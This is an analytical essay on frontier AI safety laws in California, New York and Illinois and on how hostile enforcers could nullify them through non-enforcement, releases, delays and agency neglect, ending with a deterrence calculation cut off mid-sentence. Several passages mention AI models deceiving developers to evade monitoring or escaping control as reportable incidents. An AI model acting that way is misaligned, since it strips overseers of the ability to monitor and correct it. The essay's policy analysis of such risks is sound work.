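# Designing frontier AI safety rules that survive a hostile enforcer

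## What frontier AI safety rules require and who may decline to enforce them

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require companies training the most capable AI models to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, publish those plans, and report serious incidents to a government. Three American states have passed such laws: California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. In each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the main rules, and nothing in the law clearly requires the attorney general to do so.

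Much American regulatory law works this way, and it seldom causes trouble because the people with the power to enforce a law usually accept it. But an attorney general or agency head who thinks a rule is a mistake can leave it in place and decline to apply it, which lawyers call non-enforcement. A hostile enforcer is an official who opposes the rule, whichever party they belong to. How much such an official could undo depends on what the rules require of companies.

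### The duties in the three state laws

The three laws share a template. California's came first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, says it inspired the other two. Each law trusts companies to devise their own risk controls, makes them disclose the evidence behind those controls, and gives public bodies some power to check.

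California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the enacted text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. John Bailey compares all three in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

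Who has to comply depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers.

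The statutes' central requirement is that developers write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The framework addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

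The company picks its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law penalizes it for failing to comply with its own framework. It must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it arranges, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The law also prohibits materially false statements about any of this, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

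Incident reporting applies to smaller frontier developers as well. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53's reporting requirements were narrowed in this way during its passage, and its maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate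 authority within 24 hours.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as going beyond the other two states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the California and New York bills each contained a mandatory outside check at some stage, but it was dropped from the final versions. In Illinois the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. On the face of the statute, an auditor who finds that a developer faithfully followed a weak framework would have to report compliance.

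California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. Developers may not prevent employees who work on incident risk from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. CSIS points out that RAISE has no such protection.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
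|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
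| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
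| Who sues for it | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |

Center Forward (2026) gives California's effective date, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, gives the two New York signing dates.

The penalty clauses in all three statutes name only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report a critical safety incident, but these clauses set no civil penalty if it fails to do so. For companies of that size, the duty was partly unenforceable from the start, even by officials willing to enforce it.

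Enforcing the large penalties depends almost entirely on the state attorney general. The agencies in New York and Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, but they have little power to punish beyond that. Both states also expressly rule out a private right of action, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. California has no such express bar, but it reserves the civil penalties to its attorney general and lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

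All three attorneys general are elected statewide, separately from the governor, so a governor who dislikes the law cannot simply order the attorney general not to enforce it. But the governor does choose the people who run the agencies that receive the incident reports.

### No federal equivalent yet

No comparable federal statute was in force by early December 2026. In July, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) described the states as legislating in the absence of a federal approach. After the November midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) still discussed what kind of bill could survive a presidential veto, and on 7 December *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) described a federal standard as something the next Congress could bring. The executive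 branch's own arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government early access to their models but does not require them to.

Proposals do exist, including the FRONTIER Act. The closest to the state template is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would adopt the framework, the pre-release report and California's 15-day deadline. It would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. Any law with this structure would give much of the enforcement to officials who answer to the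 president, and it would bring their decisions under federal case law that is very deferential to officials who choose not to act.

### Enforcement discretion, and the case for it

Enforcement discretion is an official's legal freedom to decide whether, when and against whom to enforce a law. Every legal system relies on it, for good reasons, though it is unpopular with people who have lost out because of it.

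The first reason an attorney general may decline to enforce these rules is a lack of money and staff. No attorney general can pursue every violation of every statute, and a frontier AI case would be expensive. The office would have to read the company's evaluation results and find experts who can tell a sound test from a poor one to decide whether the company followed its own framework. It would then have to litigate against a defendant with over half a billion dollars in revenue. An office that assigns its lawyers to fraud against pensioners instead may well do more good.

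Discretion also lets officials soften rules in cases that the drafters didn't foresee. For example, a developer might find odd entries in its logs on Monday, suspect that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and report this on Friday after four days of investigation. In New York that report may be late, if a court decides that Monday's facts were already enough for a reasonable belief. Fining the company would then be lawful but probably unwise, since it would teach other developers to avoid looking closely or to flood the state with reports of harmless anomalies. Discretion allows an official to send a warning letter instead, which would work better.

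Democracy is another reason to let governments decline to enforce some rules. Voters choose governments partly for their priorities, and that choice would matter less if a new government had to keep bringing its predecessor's cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, provided a small example in December 2025, when it voted 2–0 to vacate a 2024 consent order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Baker Botts' *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* explains that the original complaint alleged that the tool could produce fake reviews but not that anyone had posted one, and that the new commissioners found this insufficient. On the same day, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies about fake reviews. Someone can think the old order was right and still accept that elections are supposed to be able to change such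 decisions.

Legislators win elections too, and a statute states their priorities. Scarce resources and hard cases justify choosing among violations, but they don't seem to justify deciding that a whole law should have no effect. A mandate to govern is a weak substitute for the votes to repeal. In practice, though, it is hard to tell whether an enforcer is setting priorities or nullifying a law. If an attorney general's office brings no frontier AI case for three years, it might be working through more urgent matters, waiting for a strong first case, or refusing to apply a law that its head campaigned against. Outsiders, including judges, would see the same thing whichever was true.

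### Why courts seldom step in

The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Larry Chaney and other prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using the drugs, arguing that the agency had never approved them for executions. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued.

Their suit rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions in court. The act exempts decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, held that courts should presume that a refusal to enforce falls within that exemption. An agency deciding whether to act has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its wider policy and whether it has the resources, and the Court thought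 judges were badly placed to review how it weighs these factors. Rehnquist added that an agency that declines to act generally isn't using coercive power against anyone, so there is less need for a court to protect people. He compared the choice to a prosecutor's decision not to indict. No justice dissented, though Thurgood Marshall rejected the presumption and would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and upheld it as reasonable.

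The Court said the presumption can be overcome if the statute gives the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers, because a court can then measure the refusal against them. Its example was the labor law at issue in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). When a union member complained about a union election, that law required the Secretary of Labor to investigate and, on finding probable cause of a violation, to sue within 60 days. The food and drug statute, by contrast, only authorized the FDA to act. The prisoners pointed to its provision that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the Court declined to read such common wording as an order to prosecute every violator.

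That last point is relevant to AI laws. In California and Illinois, a large developer that breaks the rules "shall be subject to a civil penalty", while New York's attorney general "may" sue. Under the reasoning in *Heckler*, this difference probably matters very little, because "shall" describes the penalty the company faces and doesn't instruct the official to seek it.

The other exception is abdication. In a footnote, the Court set aside agencies that have "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounts to giving up their statutory responsibilities. It said only that the ordinary presumption against review might not hold for such a policy. Its example was *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which a federal appeals court found that the education authorities had largely stopped using their power to cut off funds to segregated schools and colleges, and ordered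 them to start again. Successful claims of this kind have been rare, perhaps partly because the exception is worded to cover express policies, and a careful official can stop enforcing a law without announcing it.

*United States v. Texas* (2023) raised a different barrier, standing to sue. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to concentrate their arrests on suspected terrorists, serious criminals and people who had recently crossed the border. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that the immigration statutes, which use the word "shall", required the government to arrest many more people, and that the shortfall cost them money for prisons and public services. A trial judge agreed and struck down the guidelines. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one because it found that the states lacked standing, the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue in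 federal court. It did not decide whether the guidelines were lawful.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, relied on an older principle that nobody has a legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. The other three reached the same result because they thought a court order wouldn't have fixed the states' problem. Justice Alito, dissenting alone, thought the financial injury was plain and warned that the ruling left presidents free to disregard Congress's commands. His objection has some force, because Texas had shown its costs and a trial court had accepted them. A safety group worried about an unpublished AI framework would have a much harder time proving that the government's inaction had harmed it.

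The majority said, however, that standing might be decided differently if Congress had recognized the injury in a statute and authorized suits over it, if the executive had wholly abandoned its duty to enforce, or if a non-enforcement policy also granted legal benefits or status. Claims of discriminatory prosecution also remain available. Of these exceptions, a drafter controls only the statutory one.

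Someone who asks a federal court to order enforcement may therefore lack standing under *Texas*, and even a plaintiff with standing may lose under *Heckler*.

Neither ruling binds a California court deciding a question of California law, and a dispute over SB 53 would most likely end up in one. State courts have their own rules on standing, some looser than the federal rules. But the traditional remedy there is a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to carry out a duty, and courts generally reserve it for duties that leave the official no choice. Whether to file a civil suit is close to a textbook example of a discretionary decision. A challenge to a state attorney general's inaction would therefore probably fail too, though this is less certain than in federal court.

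### Non-enforcement compared with repeal

Repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers of the legislature, with members' names on the record, and either a signature or enough votes to override a veto. Withdrawing a federal agency's regulation normally takes a public proposal, a comment period, and a written explanation that can withstand a court challenge. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court threw out the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because the responsible agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The carmakers' trade association, which sided with the agency, had asked the Court to review the withdrawal as leniently as a refusal to make a rule in the first place, but the Court declined.

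*Heckler* came two years later. Together, the cases give an official who dislikes a rule a strong reason to leave it in place and not enforce it. Withdrawing the rule requires a comment period and a statement of reasons, and it will probably lead to a lawsuit that the agency could lose. Declining to bring cases often requires neither a vote nor an explanation. The FTC's handling of Rytr fell somewhere in between, since the commissioners voted publicly and explained their decision. If they had silently stopped checking whether the company obeyed the order, there would have been much less to challenge.

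Non-enforcement is weaker than repeal in that the duty survives. A company that ignores it is still breaking the law, and a later attorney general can bring cases without new legislation, including over past violations if the time limit for suing hasn't run out. But non-enforcement is also much harder to see. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The public instead gets an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If an attorney general has brought no cases by then, readers of the summary may be unable to tell whether the companies complied or the office ignored violations.

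## Find every point where the rule depends on a willing official

A drafter can find most of the places where non-enforcement could defeat a bill by taking one duty at a time and asking who defines it, who triggers it, who would detect a breach, who decides to sue, who sets the penalty, who can settle the case, and who funds the work. The drafter then assumes that each official named in the answers does nothing, and marks every step that fails as a result.

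The answers differ from duty to duty, even within a single statute. Anyone can check online whether a large developer has published its safety framework, but only people with access to internal records can tell whether the developer follows it. Incident reports are even harder to check, because the public may see neither the incident nor the report. The table shows the answers for SB 53's requirement that a large developer report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

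| Step | Who acts | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Define the duty | The legislature, in the statute | Already done |
| Trigger it | The developer, by discovering an incident | No official needed, but a developer that avoids looking may never start the clock |
| Detect a breach | The Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general or an employee | **Fails** unless an employee comes forward |
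| Decide to sue | The attorney general only | **Fails** |
| Set the penalty | A court, up to $1 million | **Fails**, since no court can act without a case |
| Settle | The attorney general | **Fails**: a pending case stalls |
| Fund the work | The legislature sets the budget, and the attorney general assigns the lawyers | **Fails** |

No official can stop this duty from arising, because the legislature wrote the definition itself and the deadline runs from the developer's own discovery. Nearly everything after that depends on the attorney general. Five marks in the table therefore represent almost the same dependency, and a drafter who only counted them would misjudge the risk. It helps to note beside each official's name who can dismiss or instruct them. In California the governor can't give orders to the attorney general, so the two offices might not fail together. Under the Great American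 AI Act, the federal discussion draft, a single president could probably disable both the office that receives the reports and the lawyers who would bring the cases.

Some of the officials in the cases below actively used their powers to exempt companies, give up the government's claims or agree to a court order against themselves. So after supposing that officials do nothing, the drafter should go through the list a second time and ask what each official could do with the powers in the bill if they wanted the duty gone.

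Some points where a rule depends on a willing official are harmless. Nielson (2017), in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, says non-enforcement is inevitable and often beneficial, since some violations are so far from what the legislature had in mind that pursuing them would be "worse than silly". A bill with no such points would force officials to bring those cases. The worrying points are those where one person's inaction defeats the duty and nobody else can step in.

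### Refusing to sue

The clearest recent example of an announced refusal to enforce a law involves TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok had well over 100 million American users, so the total could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days.

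TikTok's service was back on 19 January, but Apple and Google were not reassured enough to restore the app to their stores, and reports at the time suggested that they were worried about liability. On 30 January the Justice Department promised them in writing that it would take no action, and both companies wrote back. On 11 February the attorney general, Pamela Bondi, answered with letters headed *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), which said that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" the government might have had against them for the period up to 5 April. The app returned to their stores on 13 February, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*.

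The timing suggests that the companies valued a release of claims far more than a promise not to sue. A later attorney general could have broken the promise and sued over the same conduct, unless the limitation period had run out.

Bondi went further in a second set of letters, which the Department of Justice sent on 5 April. She told Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several other companies that they had "committed no violation of the Act" and incurred no liability during a period ending on 19 June, which cleared them for about ten weeks of conduct that hadn't happened yet. The letters to Apple and Google also gave up the government's claims again, while those to Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty, Fastly and Microsoft did not. All the letters described the attorney general as the only person with authority to enforce the act, and said the department would file briefs or intervene in lawsuits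 to protect that authority.

The legal basis for this is weak. Bondi argued that Congress could not have meant the act to infringe on the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that her control of federal litigation lets her make settlements that limit what later officials can do. But the letters mention nothing that the companies gave in return, as a party to a settlement normally would. In Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2025) described the department's position as "a radical theory of presidential power" that would let a president nullify Congress's decisions on foreign affairs. A court might refuse to honor the releases, but someone would first have to bring a case, and the act's only enforcer had promised not to.

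An attorney general in California or Illinois could send a frontier developer a similar letter, and no other public lawyer could test its validity by suing for the main penalties. State law on releasing claims might limit how far the letter bound the attorney general's successor. A state official could not use the national-security argument, but the rest of the method does not depend on it.

Democratic administrations have also openly declined to enforce laws. In August 2013 James Cole, the deputy attorney general under President Obama, sent federal prosecutors a memo on marijuana, which some states had legalized but federal law still banned. He told them to concentrate on eight priorities, including sales to minors and revenue going to gangs, and generally to leave the rest to states with strong regulation of their own. Cole reserved the right to prosecute anyone and said that the memo gave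 nobody a legal defense. Jeff Sessions, President Trump's first attorney general, withdrew it in January 2018, and businesses that had relied on it had no claim to further protection. Apple and Google later insisted on removing this risk.

Each party tends to underenforce the laws it dislikes. Velikonja, in *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (2018), observes that almost every recent administration took office promising to deregulate something: Democrats offered less enforcement against law-abiding undocumented immigrants, and Republicans offered lighter rules for business. Obama's program for the undocumented parents of citizens and permanent residents went beyond nonenforcement, since the administration, as Nielson notes, claimed discretion to treat those who met certain conditions as "lawfully present." An essay for the Hoover Institution (2020) describes progressive local prosecutors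 who openly stopped enforcing some criminal laws. A drafter who expects friendly officials for the next few years should still check where the rule depends on them, because the statute will probably outlast their time in office.

### Narrowing or postponing the duty

An official with power over a rule's definitions or dates may be able to weaken it more durably than by declining to sue. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required millions of mostly small companies to tell the Treasury's financial crimes bureau who really owned them, so that criminals would find it harder to hide behind shell companies. On 27 February 2025 the bureau announced a pause in enforcement. On 2 March the Treasury went further, in a statement reproduced in Foley & Lardner's *Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* (2025). It said it would not impose penalties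 under the existing deadlines, or penalize American citizens or domestic companies after a planned change to the rules.

Lawyers advising companies that month treated this as real relief but not as a change in the law. Duane Morris' *U.S. Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of CTA Against U.S. Citizens* (2025) pointed out that the announcements could not amend the statute. Cadwalader's *US Treasury Department Suspends Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) warned that a future administration could reverse the position and that someone might challenge it in court.

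Later in March the Treasury's bureau issued an interim rule that exempted domestic companies. It relied on a clause in the statute that let the Treasury exempt further classes of company if it found that their reports wouldn't serve the public interest. Under the 2 March statement alone, a domestic company that missed its filing deadline would still have been breaking the law, though nobody would have enforced it. Once the rule was issued, assuming it was valid, the company no longer had a legal duty to file, and an administration that wanted the reports back would have to write a new rule and wait for it to take effect.

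A drafter should look carefully at any clause that lets an official make exemptions, change a threshold or accept something else as compliance. SB 53 is fairly well protected here. The California Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. But the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. An office that wanted less reporting could interpret "equivalent" loosely, though it would have to make the designation by regulation, which opponents could challenge.

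Officials can also stop enforcing a rule as soon as they announce that they will repeal it. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have put the first export controls on AI model weights and required licenses worldwide for certain advanced chips. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department said that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains.

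Export control rules are exempt from the usual comment period, so the department could have rescinded this one much faster than most agencies can rescind theirs. Even so, it first stopped enforcing the rule, which ended the rule for companies that day and left the department free to work out a replacement at its own pace. A lawyer at a Washington firm had recommended much the same approach around the start of the first Trump administration. Kelley Drye's *Option for Deregulation Under the Trump Administration* summarizes his argument that, because rescinding a final rule is hard, officials should consider an executive order suspending enforcement of certain rules instead.

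Writing the date into the statute gives limited protection because officials can still delay enforcement. The Affordable Care Act required employers with at least 50 full-time workers to offer health insurance or pay a penalty from January 2014. In July 2013 the Treasury announced in a blog post that it would not collect the penalty until 2015, and it later gave medium-sized employers until 2016. The Obama administration, which had fought hard for the law, said it was giving employers time to adapt to complicated reporting requirements. The House sued over the delay, but in 2015 a federal judge dismissed that part of the case because the House lacked standing. An administration that wanted to get rid of the mandate could have given the same explanation for the same delay.

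### Reopening settled cases and freezing pending ones

Even after a case is won, an enforcer that can reopen it can undo the result, as the FTC did when it dropped its order against Rytr, the AI writing tool. Federal law lets the commission set aside one of its own orders if facts or law have changed or if the public interest requires it. Normally the commission must first tell the company what it proposes and why, and give it 30 days to answer. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Rytr consented to the change and waived those rights, so the commission could act at once.

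The procedure exists to protect the company bound by the order. Rytr did not want to keep an order that banned it from selling a review-writing service, and nobody else in the process had the job of defending the order. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the commission by then, had dissented when the outgoing majority approved it a year earlier.

The original case was arguably weak. The commission said that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving anyone, and that the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. Ferguson had warned that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. But the review that led to the decision went well beyond weak cases. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and Inside Privacy's *FTC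 Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies Rytr as the first result.

If a state attorney general settles a frontier AI case through a private agreement, a successor could probably waive the company's remaining obligations with a letter. A court judgment is safer because the parties generally need a judge's permission to change it. A bill could require the attorney general to file any settlement as a court judgment, so that changing it would at least require a public motion before a judge who could ask questions.

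Courts can also help freeze a law, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and housing, not frontier safety. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. The defendant was Phil Weiser, the state's Democratic attorney general.

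Weiser joined his opponents in asking the court to pause the case. He said in the motion, which StateScoop quotes, that he did not intend to make rules under the act until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rulemaking was over. This was sensible, because legislators were considering a replacement. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the request in *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), which made Weiser's stated intention binding. The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

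Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes it as narrower and gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The freeze could easily outlast that date, because xAI has until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to file its request. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page shows that the office must adopt the rules before 1 January and was still taking comments on a draft in late October. If the office adopted them on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January, and the order sets no deadline for the judge to rule.

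This is much stronger than an ordinary promise of leniency. The order protects violations based on when they happen, and as worded, the attorney general can't pursue them after the freeze ends. An attorney general elected on a promise to enforce the law would inherit the order and have to ask the court to change it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the replacement law gives the attorney general exclusive enforcement authority and denies individuals the right to sue. One official's agreement was therefore enough to stop all enforcement of the statute.

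Weiser doesn't look like a hostile enforcer, and his office kept working on the rules. But a hostile attorney general could make the same agreement with a friendly plaintiff and give equally respectable reasons. The judge noted that the plaintiff, xAI, didn't oppose the pause. The judge also found that the pause would save the parties money and not hurt anyone outside the case, but nobody who stood to benefit from the law was there to disagree.

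Businesses weren't satisfied with informal leniency in Colorado either. In October Weiser's office said that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new law. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement does not bind later decisions and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. He asked for a year's delay or a grace period. Failing a binding extension, he wanted the policy written into the rules, along with a chance to fix violations before facing penalties. A successor could drop an informal policy in an afternoon but would need a new rulemaking to remove a written one, which gives companies good reason to ask for this and a drafter equally good reason to be wary of it.

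### Quiet neglect and weakened agencies

All the cases so far left a public record, which probably makes them unrepresentative. An official can open fewer investigations without publishing anything, so that kind of inaction may go undocumented.

Drawing on examples from George W. Bush's presidency, Deacon (2010) argues in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement* that courts' reluctance to review refusals to prosecute gives presidents who want less regulation an incentive to manipulate enforcement. He objects mainly that this hides policy decisions from voters. He suggests that courts should review other agency decisions, such as formal rule changes, less strictly, so that presidents would have less reason to avoid them.

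That would make non-enforcement less attractive by making repeal more attractive, which is a poor choice for someone trying to keep a safety rule in force. It makes more sense for someone who cares mainly about accountability, since voters can at least see a repeal. The TikTok and Treasury cases also suggest that secrecy is only part of the appeal of non-enforcement. The Obama and Trump administrations were willing to defend their announced refusals in public, and they may have cared more about acting quickly and avoiding review.

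Reducing an agency's ability to enforce anything is slower but can do more lasting damage. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) define the term as the systematic undermining of an agency's capacity to do what its statute requires. Their examples include leaving posts empty, going without permanent leaders, sidelining experts, moving resources elsewhere, loading staff with busywork and damaging the agency's reputation. They consider the first Trump administration perhaps the most extreme recent case, but they also point to Richard Nixon's refusal to spend money Congress had appropriated and to deliberate understaffing under Ronald Reagan. More recently, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told staff to stop most of their work in February 2025.

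Freeman and Jacobs find little in existing law to prevent this. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as outside the act. Presidents can also work around the laws that protect civil servants, limit acting appointments and require appropriated money to be spent. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that Congress itself has to push back, though they acknowledge that every option they propose faces serious political obstacles.

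They contrast all this with "substantive" deregulation, which weakens particular rules or policies and, in their view, includes shifts in enforcement priorities. They consider it easier to see, challenge and reverse. This seems too optimistic about enforcement, given how rarely courts review a refusal to act, and Deacon's account fits the case law better. But they are right that lost capacity takes longer to restore. A new attorney general can reverse a policy on the first day in office, but rebuilding a team that understands dangerous-capability evaluations could take years.

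Frontier AI rules are especially vulnerable to this because so few officials would work on them. An office that receives incident reports might need only a handful of people who can tell a serious loss-of-control event from a logging error. If three of them left and the governor's appointee didn't replace them, the office could keep acknowledging reports without anyone understanding them. In the seven-question check, this failure belongs under funding, but it would also disable detection. It might also keep the attorney general from deciding to sue, if that office relied on the same experts.

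### Signs that enforcement has stopped

Each method leaves different traces. Every trace could also have an innocent explanation, so a drafter or watchdog should treat it as a reason to ask questions.

| Method | What to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced refusal | Executive orders, press statements, letters to companies | A short grace period for a new rule |
| Narrowing or delay | New exemptions, postponed dates, a promised rescission that never appears | A real drafting problem |
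| Reopened settlement | Orders that the enforcer changes with the company's consent | A weak original case |
| Freeze during litigation | Joint or unopposed requests for a pause, dropped suits and appeals | A legislature about to change the law |
| Quiet neglect | Fewer investigations, suits and penalties for each report or complaint | Better compliance |
| Weakened agency | Vacancies, acting heads, unspent money, missed deadlines for rules and reports | Slow hiring or general budget cuts |

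Case counts work badly as a measure when a law covers only a few companies. Suppose that a willing attorney general would bring one frontier AI case every two years on average, at random intervals. The chance of seeing no cases would still be about 22% (e^−1.5) over three years. It would fall to about 5% (e^−3) over six years, but by then the state might be on its second attorney general since the law passed. Environmental agencies carry out thousands of inspections a year, so a change shows up in their figures much sooner.

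Staffing and missed deadlines are therefore better early signs of trouble for these laws. Outsiders can often check whether an office has a permanent head, how many of its technical posts are filled and whether it has published a summary that was due. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due in 2027. If it doesn't appear, enforcement discretion would be a poor excuse, because publishing a summary doesn't require deciding which company to pursue.

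Velikonja argues that agencies should give reasons for large shifts in enforcement, as they already must for changes to rules, so that the press and Congress can compare those reasons with what the agencies do. For example, an office that said it was concentrating on the most dangerous violations would have a hard time explaining why it had not opened an inquiry after a developer reported a stolen model.

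Important parts of an openly announced policy can still be hidden from the public. Trump's order on TikTok was public from the first day, but the letters giving up the government's claims were not. Tan (2025), in *AG/DOJ Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act to TikTok*, asked the Justice Department for such letters under the Freedom of Information Act and noted that the attorney general's office had answered an earlier request with "no records". The letters became public only in July, nearly five months after Bondi released Apple and Google from liability.

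## Estimate what the duty is worth when enforcement is doubtful

A duty that nobody enforces this year may still influence a company, because the company doesn't know who will hold office in three years. A drafter can put rough numbers on that uncertainty and use them to work out which clauses of a bill matter most, even if the numbers are guesses.

### The deterrence condition

Economists usually start from a simple model of a company that weighs only penalties. It complies when

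p × F > C

where p is the chance of paying a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and C is what complying would cost. The chance p combines several steps, since someone has to detect the breach, the enforcer has to sue, and a court has to agree. If the chances of those are 50%, 10% and 40%, then p is 2%. A hostile enforcer can push the second number close to zero.

A later enforcer may sue over the same breach, so the company should add up the expected penalties for each future year:

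E = Σ pₜ × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 0 to T

Here pₜ is the chance, judged today, that the penalty comes in year t, and r is the annual rate at which the company discounts future costs. The sum stops at year T, when the limitation period (the time allowed for suing) runs out.

Suppose a large developer releases a model and publishes the required risk assessment 90 days late. Under a statute that allows a penalty of $1 million a day, it could pay up to $90 million. If the developer sees a 2% chance of enforcement now, the expected penalty is $1.8 million. If it also sees a 15% chance that a new attorney general will win the full penalty three years later, the expected penalty from that later case is $13.5 million, or about $10.1 million today when discounted at 10% a year. The second column repeats the calculation for a statute that caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, treating the whole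 breach as one violation.

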